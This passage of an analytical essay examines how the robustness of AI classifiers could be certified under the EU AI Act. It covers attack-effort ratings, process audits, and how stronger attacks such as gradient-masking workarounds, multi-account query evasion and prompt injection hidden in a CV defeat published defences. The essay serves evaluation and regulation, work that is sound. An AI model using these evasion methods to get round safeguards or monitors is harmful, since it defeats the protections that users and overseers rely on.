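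Certification programmes add pass marks. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry association for secure sign-in, requires tests with six species of fake from level A, which are easier to make, and eight from level B. The laboratory uses 15 test subjects. A fingerprint or face reader used for signing in may accept at most 15% of the fakes for a lower-level certificate and 7% for a higher one. Software that compares a selfie with an identity document may accept at most 7% for any one species and 4% across all of them.

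These samples are small. Suppose a laboratory makes ten attempts per subject with each species, or 150 attempts per species. A 7% limit then allows ten successes. If the attempts are independent, a rate of 7% has a standard uncertainty of about 2.1 percentage points. But if a fake of one person always works and a fake of another never does, only the number of subjects matters, and the uncertainty rises to about 6.6 points. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below its limits for ordinary recognition errors because results vary from test to test.

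A 2018 draft of the requirements allowed rates of just under 20% for most species and just under 50% for the others. The FIDO Alliance lowered the limit to 7% in 2020, introduced the 15% level in 2021 and added deepfake videos in 2023.

The ISO standard also links success rates to effort. Its list of terms, as reproduced by nlfnorm.cz, a Czech information service on product rules, includes an accept rate "at the given attack potential". A related standard, ISO/IEC 19989-3 (ISO/IEC, 2020), applies Common Criteria to the detection of fakes. Reporting success rates by level of effort would also suit the mole classifier. A laboratory could report, for example, that a proficient attacker with an ordinary computer and one day can flip the result for 10% of the photographs, and an expert with a month can flip it for 40%. This is more informative than a success rate or an effort grade alone.

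Like Article 15, FIDO certification covers more than the model. *ISO PAD and FIDO Comparison* (2022), by the test laboratory iBeta, describes the certification as a test of the full system, including whether it correctly recognises the enrolled person. However, presentation attacks go through the sensor, so the results provide little evidence of how well a system resists an attacker who alters the pixels of a file. Most of these products also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk biometric category, because Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

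### Proposals for AI in general

Other kinds of AI have no comparable scheme yet. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) criticises earlier security tests because researchers had designed most of them for a single application, classifier and attack. It proposes starting from a general model of the adversary and using it to choose which attacks to simulate. A graded scheme also needs such a model, along with agreed scores for the resources the adversary uses.

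A presentation from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2022), the international committee for IT standards, outlined a uniform framework for assessing AI, with modular tests called TAISEC and TAISEM. Like Common Criteria, it combined criteria with an evaluation method. But BSI (2023), Germany's federal cybersecurity office, told a conference that methods and tools for auditing AI either did not exist or were "not yet sufficiently applicable in practice". BSI had developed a "certification readiness matrix" with the association of German inspection companies (TÜV-Verband) and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI. The matrix shows that security is only one of several dimensions of auditing an AI system.

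BSI has since produced more concrete material, and it lists empirical robustness tests of AI systems that recognise traffic signs. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), an article by the security company usd, reports that BSI published criteria in August 2025 for evaluating AI in finance and federal administration. usd's *A5* (2026) describes a broader draft framework with criteria and an audit method. BSI invited comments on it until 31 August 2026. Such frameworks could include an effort scale, but someone would still have to decide how many points to assign to a week of the attacker's work or to a stolen model.

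BSI's advice on language models supports the reasoning behind this view. It concerns evasion attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. The Decoder quotes BSI as warning that there is "no single bullet proof solution". Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* reports that the recommended measures significantly increase the effort an attack requires without guaranteeing immunity. Even if no product is immune, a buyer can compare how much effort it takes to attack each one.

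### Rating an attack on the mole classifier

ENISA's tables are for smart cards and similar devices, so the following rating is only an illustration. The attacker has an account with an online version of the mole classifier and can upload photographs and read its scores. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that works by trial and error, needs up to 5,000 queries per photograph. The software is public, and even a high-end graphics card counts as standard equipment. A proficient attacker gets the attack working within a week and passes the program on to someone with no special skills.

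The table shows the points for developing the attack plus the points for repeating it. In the first case, the service answers at least two queries per second, so 5,000 queries take less than an hour. In the second, the provider limits each account to 100 queries a day, so the same number of queries takes 50 days. In the third, the attacker uses ten accounts to get around the limit, each of which counts as a sample, and needs five days per photograph.

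| Factor | No query limit | 100 queries a day | 100 queries a day, ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 + 0 | 5 + 8 | 3 + 4 |
| Expertise | 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 + 2 |
| Equipment | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 |
| Total | 7 | 18 | 15 |
| Rating | None | Basic | None |

The query limit raises the rating even though the model and its robust accuracy stay the same. Supporters would see this as an advantage, because the limit does make the system harder to attack. The third case shows why the team has to look for the attack that takes the least effort. A laboratory that didn't think of opening more accounts would rate the system too highly.

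The scale also seems too coarse for AI. Suppose an expert spends more than four months developing an attack with public information and an ordinary computer, then releases a program that anyone can run in minutes. Developing the attack is worth 12 points and repeating it 2, so the total of 14 is still too low for a rating. Most attacks on image classifiers need only software, so many classifiers would end up in the same bottom category.

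Supporters can reply that AI needs its own tables, as smart cards did. ENISA's tables replace the general ones in Common Criteria because experience with smart cards showed that finer distinctions were needed. But AI evaluators have less experience to draw on, and ESSA notes that even the values for burglary tools are subjective and that committees have to compromise on them.

### Evaluators' skill

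A product looks stronger when a less skilled team tests it. According to the introduction to EN 1143-1, the results and repeatability of its manual tests depend on the team's skill. The standard recommends that laboratories get accredited, take part in cooperative tests and exchange experience.

Small differences between teams' scores don't change a broad grade unless the scores are near a boundary. In the smart-card tables, changing the attacker from proficient to expert adds 3 points for developing the attack and 2 for repeating it. The Enhanced-Basic band is only 4 points wide, so a disagreement about expertise alone could move a card from Basic to Moderate. The certification body can settle such a dispute, but by judgement rather than measurement. Interlaboratory comparisons could test whether separate teams would reach similar grades for AI systems.

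This is a weakness compared with AutoAttack, which gives nearly the same figure every time. Supporters of grading can reply that repeatability is of limited use if attackers don't follow the test method. A standard could also combine the two, using a fixed attack as the minimum test and giving a team a set number of days to find one that takes less effort.

### AI tools that make attacks cheaper

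The effort needed for an attack can drop quickly. ENISA's definition of an expert includes being able to turn a new paper into a working attack, and AI coding agents can now do much of that work. An attack that takes an expert more than a month to develop scores 10 points for time and expertise. If an AI tool lets a layman develop it in less than a day, it scores 1 point. That 9-point drop could turn a Moderate rating into a Basic one without any change to the product.

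AI was already helping with attacks on cryptographic hardware some years ago. BSI reports that its team used AI methods to win two disciplines of a contest at a leading conference in 2018 and the overall contest in 2020. BSI presents this as progress in evaluation, because laboratories can use the same tools to find weaknesses before criminals do.

ENISA acknowledges that its equipment tables need regular revision because computing power grows and tools become cheaper, but revisions take time. The EU's certification group endorsed version 2 of the smart-card document in March 2025, and ENISA's web page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), dates the applicable version to 16 December 2025. The last two editions of the standard for safes are seven years apart. Revisions at either pace would lag behind tools that change within months.

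Supporters can argue that effort should be graded precisely because new tools reduce it, since an attacker who needs a day instead of a month is a bigger threat. A test using a fixed reference attack would give the same robust accuracy before and after the tools appeared. Effort ratings are also fairly easy to update if the laboratory has recorded each step of the attack, because it can often recalculate the rating without repeating the attack. The laboratory would still have to check whether the new tools make a different attack easier, and the certification scheme would need rules for renewing or withdrawing certificates.

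### Attacks that cost nothing to repeat

Opening a second safe takes a burglar about as much time and noise as opening the first, but a program that fools the mole classifier can be copied with no further effort. Every copy of the classifier has the same parameters, so a photograph that fools one will normally fool them all. If the product runs on the user's own computer, the provider also can't count queries.

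The smart-card scheme deals with part of this problem by rating development and repetition separately. If an attacker extracts a master key that all cards share, repeating the attack gets no points. But the scheme adds the two ratings. Suppose several experts need more than a month, closely guarded design information and specialised equipment to find such a key. That is worth 5 + 7 + 6 + 3 = 21 points, so the card counts as Enhanced-Basic even though everyone who gets the key can attack without further effort.

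An AI standard could avoid this by setting a separate minimum for the effort needed to repeat an attack. The mole classifier would then fail if a layman with a published program could change its classification of a photograph in under an hour, however long the program took to write. Providers could meet the minimum with a more robust model or with measures that make each attempt take more effort, such as identity checks for new accounts. The rule would be strict for products that run offline, because the model itself would have to provide nearly all of the resistance.

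## The view that the law should test the provider's process, not a number

A minimum effort for repeating an attack is still a number that someone has to choose. Supporters of a process-based law doubt that any single limit could suit a mole classifier, a credit-scoring program and a border-control camera, and they expect new attacks or better defences to soon make any limit obsolete. They want compliance to depend on whether the provider worked out who might attack the system and how, tested it against those attacks, dealt with the weaknesses it found and documented the work.

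An inspector could check this for any kind of AI. For the mole classifier, the inspector would read the threat model, ask why it leaves out stickers on the skin, go through the test reports and find out who judged the remaining risk acceptable. Parts of the AI Act already work this way. Article 9 requires a risk management system, Article 17 requires a quality management system, and Annex IV requires a technical file with signed and dated test reports.

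### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. Defining it requires specifying which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

They illustrate the choice of performance measure with two video systems. A filter that protects children should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept many false alarms. The choice also matters for the mole classifier. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 test photographs show suspicious moles and 500 show harmless ones. Under attack, one classifier still recognises 100 of the suspicious moles and 440 of the harmless ones, while another recognises 440 of the suspicious moles and 100 of the harmless ones. Both have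 a robust accuracy of 54%, but the first misses 400 suspicious moles and the second misses 60.

A standard could solve this particular problem by setting separate limits for the two kinds of error. It is harder to decide which changes a system must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images:

| | Kidney cancer in tissue slides | Tuberculosis in chest X-rays |
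|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | Six attacks, each at three strengths | X-rays from the United States instead of China |
| Reported result | AUROC before and after, attack success rate | AUROC before and after |

AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The two systems do similar jobs with similar technology, but a laboratory could not substitute one study's test for the other's.

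This comparison is more informative about robustness in general than about attacks. A change of hospital or country is accidental, so it falls under paragraph 4 of Article 15, while the attacks on the tissue slides fall under paragraph 5. Although the two research teams asked different questions, a provider selling either product in the EU has to consider both paragraphs, because someone can alter an X-ray file as easily as a tissue scan.

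The paper's other examples are more convincing about attacks. Protection against attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter for an epidemiologist's model of how a virus spreads. One attack on language models that answer medical questions adds misleading details about the patient, a change that no limit on brightness values could describe. These examples make a strong case against one limit for all AI, but a committee might still be able to set a limit for each type of product, as the FIDO Alliance does for fingerprint readers.

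### Standards in layers

Tamponi and colleagues themselves want more detailed standards for each domain. Under their proposal, general standards would set out common terms and principles for all AI, and domain standards would list the changes that matter in each domain, their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of current test methods and benchmarks, to which providers could suggest additions. The organisations could update the repository faster than a standard, which matters because benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

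However, the repository would give no presumption of conformity, and Tamponi and colleagues accept that providers' contributions would be purely informative. A provider would therefore get the presumption for using an outdated method from a cited standard, but not for relying only on a better method from the repository.

Tamponi and colleagues also do not defend a law that tests only procedure. They warn that very general standards could leave so much room for interpretation that compliance becomes superficial, and they note that the Commission's request to the standards bodies calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures. A standard that can't cover every use should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of standards for all sectors but also expects them to be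 clear enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible.

### Why the law cannot demand full resistance

Because attackers keep adapting, Nolte and colleagues don't expect providers of complex models to stop every attack, even of a known type. They read Article 15 as requiring providers to keep the remaining risk acceptable and to balance resistance to attack against the Act's other requirements.

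Robustness proofs are a partial exception, because no attack within the budget can defeat them. The argument also excludes only a minimum of 100% robust accuracy. A minimum of 50% wouldn't demand full resistance, so supporters of testing only the process still have to show that no lower minimum would be reasonable. Nolte and colleagues don't try to show this. They want standards to define the required level, and they leave specific metrics and thresholds to future work.

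Their reading of Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component supports the process view more strongly. For the mole classifier, the components include the training photographs, any network that the provider bought and adapted, the filter for odd-looking files and the classifier itself. Measuring robust accuracy on altered photographs would not reveal that a supplier had tampered with the bought network. The components can also affect each other. For example, a filter tuned to catch attacks on the current classifier may miss attacks on a retrained version. A documented assessment can cover all of this, even without a formula for combining the findings into one number.

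Nolte and colleagues also suggest a way to decide, without measuring anything, which weaknesses count as AI-specific. The assessor imagines replacing the AI model with rules written by human experts. If the weakness disappears, it is AI-specific. The pixel attack on the mole classifier would count, but a stolen administrator password would not, because it would work just as well against a system that used the rules.

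### What an audit should contain

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, worked out what such an inspection should cover. They screened 2,890 records from three academic databases and Google Scholar, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them. They then invited 1,720 people found on GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each requirement on a five-point scale. They received 143 responses and used 128, from practitioners and researchers with relevant experience. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". For 41 of the 43 requirements, at least 75% of respondents agreed. In response to two comments, they added a 44th requirement on models, data and services from outside suppliers.

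Their audit starts from a written robustness claim. It names the system, the behaviour that must be maintained, the conditions and the result that counts as acceptable. The auditor then judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Among other things, the requirements call for:

- reasons for anything that the audit leaves out
- tests with adversarial examples or other stresses, and a second method where one is not enough
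- an independent reviewer with enough access to the system
- a new assessment when the data, the model or the known attacks change.

An auditor's access limits what they can conclude. An auditor who can only submit photographs to the mole classifier learns less than one who has its parameters, and even the parameters don't show what the provider found in its internal tests.

The survey is good evidence that people in the field find these requirements sensible, but weaker evidence that the requirements work. It is easy to agree that data should be checked for errors. More than nine in ten invitees didn't reply. The database searches also required terms such as "practitioner" and "interview" or "survey", which probably excluded much of the technical research on attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real robustness audits.

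The list doesn't support replacing numbers with procedure either. Its first requirement is to use standardised metrics where they exist, so that results are comparable across systems and audits. Another is to use thresholds that suit the domain.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

The draft standard for Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, prEN 18282, seems to follow the process view closely. The draft's catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, includes a public sample with the table of contents, the introduction and some of the definitions. According to the table of contents, the provider examines the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, selects measures, tests the system and documents the work. The draft groups the measures for adversarial examples under "prevent", "detect", "respond", "resolve" and "control".

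Clause 11, on testing, covers the events that trigger a test during the system's life, tests for each main type of attack, and red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. The part on adversarial testing has sections on general requirements, identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These headings suggest that the provider chooses the attacks, whereas a reference method would prescribe them.

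The clause ends with a section called "Acceptance criteria", but the public sample stops earlier, in the definitions. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers the full draft from €149.80. The table of contents shows that the acceptance criteria take up less than a page, because the section starts on page 39, as do the two sections before it and the next clause. The part on adversarial testing is about a page long. These lengths leave little room to specify an attack in every detail, let alone separate limits for different products.

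A standard can also make another document's test method binding by listing it as a normative reference. The draft has no normative references, according to Clause 2, and its only binding annex deals with AI-specific assets. A provider could therefore follow the draft without using the methods in the ISO/IEC 24029 series or any other outside test standard.

The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". Objective criteria don't have to be numerical. For example, a standard could require the provider to run at least one attack that uses the model's parameters. Two inspectors would agree on whether the provider had done so, but the rule would not limit how many photographs the attack may cause the model to misclassify.

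Two of the draft's principles give providers more freedom. One allows alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. This is reasonable for a provider that builds on a bought model and can't access its parameters, but the result depends heavily on who reviews the justification. The other principle is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, so the draft aims for proportionate measures based on evidence rather than a guarantee against every attack.

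The definitions are also flexible. An adversarial example contains a "small perturbation", but the definition doesn't specify how small. A sticker next to a mole might not qualify, although it would fit the draft's broader definition of model evasion.

The draft may still change. DIN's comment period ended on 15 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry gives no result for the European enquiry.

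### A complete file and a weak product

The main objection to the process view is that a provider can document its work properly and still sell a fragile product. Suppose the provider of the mole classifier lists the likely threats, tests with projected gradient descent (PGD) and records a robust accuracy of 78%. It concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable and signs the file. But the attack used a poorly chosen loss function, and a market surveillance authority's laboratory measures a robust accuracy of 41% with a better one.

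If the harmonised standard requires only a documented test and a justification, the provider has followed it and has the presumption of conformity. The 41% doesn't contradict the file, because the provider never claimed a particular result under the stronger attack. The authority would have to argue that the choice of attack was unreasonable, and no measurement can settle that dispute between experts. The provider also has reason to contest the decision, because fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues note.

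Croce and Hein's tests of published classifiers show that this worry is realistic. Some of the developers' own results were far too optimistic even though other experts could criticise their published tests, and a confidential technical file gets much less scrutiny.

The wording of Article 15 also supports the objection. Paragraph 5 requires the system to be resilient, and Nolte and colleagues point out that it mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 also mentions organisational measures. The duties to manage risk and quality are in other articles, so a provider could fulfil them and still breach Article 15 because its classifier is easy to fool.

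### Replies from management systems and medical devices

Supporters can reply that an authority can learn more from the file than the objection assumes. AutoAttack has been public since 2020. If a provider used only a much weaker attack in 2026 and didn't explain why, an inspector could criticise the file without running any attack. Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand. The authority can repeat the provider's test, and if the same attack and settings give 60% instead of the 78% in the file, either the file is wrong or the product has changed. Repeating the test would not catch a provider that chose a weak attack and reported the result honestly, unless the standard also set a minimum list of attacks.

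A quality system also continues after the sale, and can require the provider to retest whenever someone publishes a better attack. A test result covers only one version of the product and the attacks known at the time. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes EN 18286, the quality management standard, as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the whole Act. On that reading, an easily fooled classifier is itself a sign that the provider's quality system has failed.

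Other EU product laws also rely on processes. CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2026) is a draft standard on how manufacturers should find, manage and fix vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. It supports the Cyber Resilience Act, which combines such duties with requirements for the product itself.

The longest experience with this approach comes from medical devices. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for these devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the acceptable level. No single level would suit both a thermometer and a heart valve. Outsiders still check the manufacturer's work. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, notified bodies audit the makers of all but the lowest-risk devices at least once a year. They must also make an unannounced visit and test samples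 at least once every five years.

A breast implant scandal shows why the samples matter. In 2010 the French authorities found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had been using industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had never ordered a test of the implants. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law then in force imposed no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits. Unlike an honest provider with a weak test, the manufacturer had deceived its auditors, but checking the product itself could have exposed the problem in either case.

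Medical devices also have to pass measured tests. Under IEC 60601-1, for example, equipment in direct contact with the heart may leak no more than 10 microamperes through the patient in normal use. Risk management covers the hazards such tests miss. Adversarial robustness has no comparable test in EU law yet, so a process standard would have to work without one.

A process test would also often have to work without an outside auditor. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, assesses its own system, and nobody outside the company has to examine its threat model or choice of attacks before the sale.

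## Whether dependence on the attack can be treated as measurement uncertainty

A better attack can lower any robustness figure, whether the provider got it from a fixed program, a team of testers or its own documented process. Laboratories normally state how far a reading may be off. If they could do this for the choice of attack, robust accuracy would fit into the usual system of uncertainty budgets and guard bands. But for most classifiers, nobody knows how to estimate how far a better attack could lower the result.

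### An error with a known sign and an unknown size

Let r* be a classifier's true worst-case accuracy, meaning the share of test photographs it gets right under every change within the perturbation budget. Let r be the robust accuracy that a laboratory finds with a particular attack, and c the share of photographs that the classifier gets right and that have a robustness proof. Then:

c ≤ r* ≤ r

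A photograph that withstands every allowed change also withstands the changes the attack tried, so r* can't be higher than r. A photograph with a proof withstands every allowed change, so r* can't be lower than c. Suppose 630 of the 1,000 mole photographs survive an attack, as in the earlier example, and 450 of these have proofs. The laboratory has neither a proof nor a successful attack for the other 180, so the true figure is between 45% and 63%.

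The attack's error, r − r*, is never negative, so the laboratory knows its direction. But the laboratory doesn't know the size of the error, so it can't subtract it as it could with a gauge that always reads 2 kPa too high.

Repeating the test doesn't reveal the amount either. Each result is r* plus the share of photographs whose weaknesses this attack always misses, plus a random error that varies from run to run. Averaging ten runs cuts the scatter from the random error to about a third, but it doesn't change the share the attack always misses. It helps more to count a photograph as a failure if the attack succeeds on any run. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that such repetitions can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more. But an attack that follows a misleading gradient will probably do so on every run.

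Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, ran AutoAttack ten times on 100 photographs. The classifier's average robust accuracy was 61.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, so the statistical uncertainty of the average was less than one point. Attacks designed for this classifier then reduced its robust accuracy to 10.9%. AutoAttack had therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at least 50 points, and nothing in the ten runs indicated this error. The classifier would not be eligible for RobustBench, because it adds random noise to its inputs.

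Much smaller errors would still dominate an uncertainty budget. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a 2025 paper on fast adversarial training, CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with one method scored 51.31% under a 50-step version of projected gradient descent (PGD) and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a drop of almost 9 points. In the mole example, the standard uncertainty from sampling is 1.5 points. If a stronger attack lowers the result from 63% to 53%, the drop is more than six times as large. A laboratory that entered both figures in its budget would get:

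√(1.5² + 10²) ≈ 10.1 points

Testing a hundred times as many photographs would reduce the sampling part to 0.15 points, but the total would fall only to 10.0 points. If the laboratory left the attack out of the uncertainty budget, a result of 63% would seem to clear a limit of 55% by more than five standard uncertainties, even though the true figure is at most 53%.

### Gradient masking

Many of the largest errors come from gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient gives PGD and similar attacks no useful direction for finding them.

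Suppose the mole classifier first rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. Raising a value from 100 to 101 has no effect because both round to 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to find an attack. But raising the value from 100 to 108 rounds it to 112, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 16. The rounding stops PGD without making the classifier safer. An attacker can get around it by keeping the rounding when computing the classifier's answer and ignoring it when computing the gradient.

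*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this technique and dealt with two other causes of masking. If a classifier adds random noise, the gradient differs each time, so the attacker averages it over many random draws. If a classifier runs a long chain of calculations, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous, so the attacker reformulates the problem to avoid the chain.

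A provider can mask gradients without meaning to. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in models without any step like rounding. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES, a common way of training classifiers on adversarial examples, sometimes produces masked gradients and sometimes doesn't, even with the same settings.

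Masking often leaves signs. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attack that ignores gradients does better than one that uses them.
- Random changes succeed where the gradient-based attack fails.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Even unlimited changes don't defeat the classifier completely.

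The checklist for gradient obfuscation came with a warning that it may not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the checklist can't be the basis for a conclusive test.

A laboratory can also check the attack itself, much as it would calibrate an instrument. Zhang and colleagues used an existing method in which the tester retrains the classifier's last layer so that every photograph is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack to see how many it finds. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed only 60% of these tests, so it was too weak. A perfect score would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the retrained classifier differs slightly from the product.

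### The record of broken defences

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading conference. The developers had claimed, without proof, that all nine withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits the developers had set. One of the seven randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", and their own best attack left an accuracy of 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to zero. The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, and the claims about them held up.

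Developers then began to test more thoroughly, using adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and defeated all of them.

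Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without tailoring it to their own. In one defence, k-Winners-Take-All, each layer of the network keeps only its most active neurons. A tiny change to the photograph switches different neurons on, so the gradient is valid only over a very short distance. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to find an attack direction that worked.

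In Croce and Hein's re-test with AutoAttack, also from 2020, eight of the 49 classifiers fell more than 30 points below their reported figures.

Later defences often processed each photograph before or while classifying it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested a range of systems that adjust to each input. None was significantly more robust than an ordinary classifier with a fixed defence, and some weakened the underlying classifier.

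Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested defences that add noise to a photograph and then remove it with an image generator, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. Removing the noise takes dozens of steps, and computing the exact gradient through all of them needs too much memory. Earlier tests had approximated the gradient poorly, and Lee and Kim got a better approximation by using a shorter version of the process. On one such defence, DiffPure, robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD with gradients averaged over the noise. *ADBM* (2024) judged even this test insufficient and measured about 42% in one configuration.

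The table shows some of the largest drops. All the classifiers use CIFAR-10 photographs and a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | How it works | Earlier attack | Stronger attack | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | An image generator cleans the photograph first | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Layers keep only the most active neurons; adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
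| DiffPure | An image generator removes added noise | 74.38% | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP | Similar to DiffPure | 75.59% | 24.06% | Lee and Kim |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | Combines noisy copies at several resolutions | 61.8% | 10.9% | Zhang and colleagues |

Some re-tests find only a small error. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, a 2024 paper on training with gradient penalties, reports that an extended version of AutoAttack increased the success rate against its main classifier by only 0.08%, while using more than five times as much computation. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as the notable exception among defences without proofs, because attacks eventually broke all the others.

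### Language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks overcame most of the published language-model defences it tested. It is also harder to say what r* means for these models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacks now deals with problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems, which remain largely unsolved.

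The definition of r* depends on a list of allowed changes, but researchers rarely limit what an attacker may type into a language model. They also have to decide whether an answer is harmful, and often leave this to a second language model. A defence with a filter similar to that judge can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judge misses. Rando and colleagues also note that skilled people still find worse failures than automated attacks do, so r depends on who does the testing. Companies update their models without notice, so a second laboratory may unknowingly test a different system.

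Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that stopping a model from ever giving certain answers might be easier than classifying every altered photograph correctly. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average but see little improvement in the worst case.

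The argument applies only partly to a program that ranks job applicants. If an applicant hides instructions in a CV, the attack succeeds when the CV reaches the top ten, and no judge has to decide whether the output is harmful. But neither c nor r* has a clear meaning until a standard limits what the applicant may write.

### Estimating the error from past re-tests

A laboratory could try to estimate the attack's error from past results. Croce and Hein give before-and-after figures for 25 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack's result was on average 11.5 points below the figure the developers had reported, with a median drop of 4.0 points. The result changed by less than 6 points for sixteen classifiers and fell by between 11 and 40 for the other nine. A single standard deviation would describe neither group well, and a laboratory testing a new product doesn't know which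 group the product belongs to.

When metrologists know only that an error lies within some range, they often treat every value in the range as equally likely. They correct the result by the midpoint of the range and take the width divided by √12 as the standard uncertainty. If the attack's error is between 0 and 10 points, the mole classifier's 63% becomes 58% ± 6.5 points, including sampling. If it is between 0 and 40, the result is 43% ± 23 points, which would be of little use to a regulator. The outcome depends almost entirely on the range, which somebody has to choose.

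Published re-tests are also a poor sample. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that might propose a defence. They narrowed these down to 211 clearly different defences with public code, and got 46 of them to run. By their count, researchers have shown just over thirty published defences to be ineffective. The selection can distort an estimate in both directions:

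- Researchers probably prefer to attack defences that look weak, and an attack that fails is harder to publish. Both make errors look larger than they typically are.
- Tramèr and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues looked for variety and left out defences that closely resembled others. There are dozens of variants of adversarial training, which usually holds up, so their samples contain fewer of these than the literature does.
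- Breaking one defence no longer counts as a research contribution, according to Carlini and colleagues, so some failures may never appear in print.
- Several developers didn't answer Croce and Hein's requests or couldn't supply a model. Nobody knows how those defences would have done.
- A re-test measures only the difference between two attacks. The stronger attack may also miss adversarial examples, so the true error can be larger.

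The record also goes out of date. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini and colleagues have since given AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defences, and the best agent had a success rate of 21%. In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, several agents together broke 37%. These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models can probably break more. An allowance based on attacks that experts developed by hand may therefore be too small for a product on sale in 2028.

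An estimate is easier to defend for a narrow class of products, such as the classifiers that RobustBench admits. An allowance of one percentage point would cover the best known attacks on nearly all the classifiers in its main table. A standard could use such an allowance for this class if it also required checks for gradient masking, but other products would need a different approach.

### Reporting a range from c to r

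Reporting both c and r avoids having to guess. Croce and Hein give figures for a classifier of handwritten digits that its developers had trained to make its robustness provable. The developers reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%. AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, and the proved accuracy is 93.32%. The true worst-case accuracy on these images therefore lies between the last two figures, and the developers' own figure is well above that range. The range is 0.64 points wide, or 64 of the 10,000 test images. The expanded uncertainty from sampling is about 0.5 points, so here the attack contributes about as much as an ordinary source of uncertainty.

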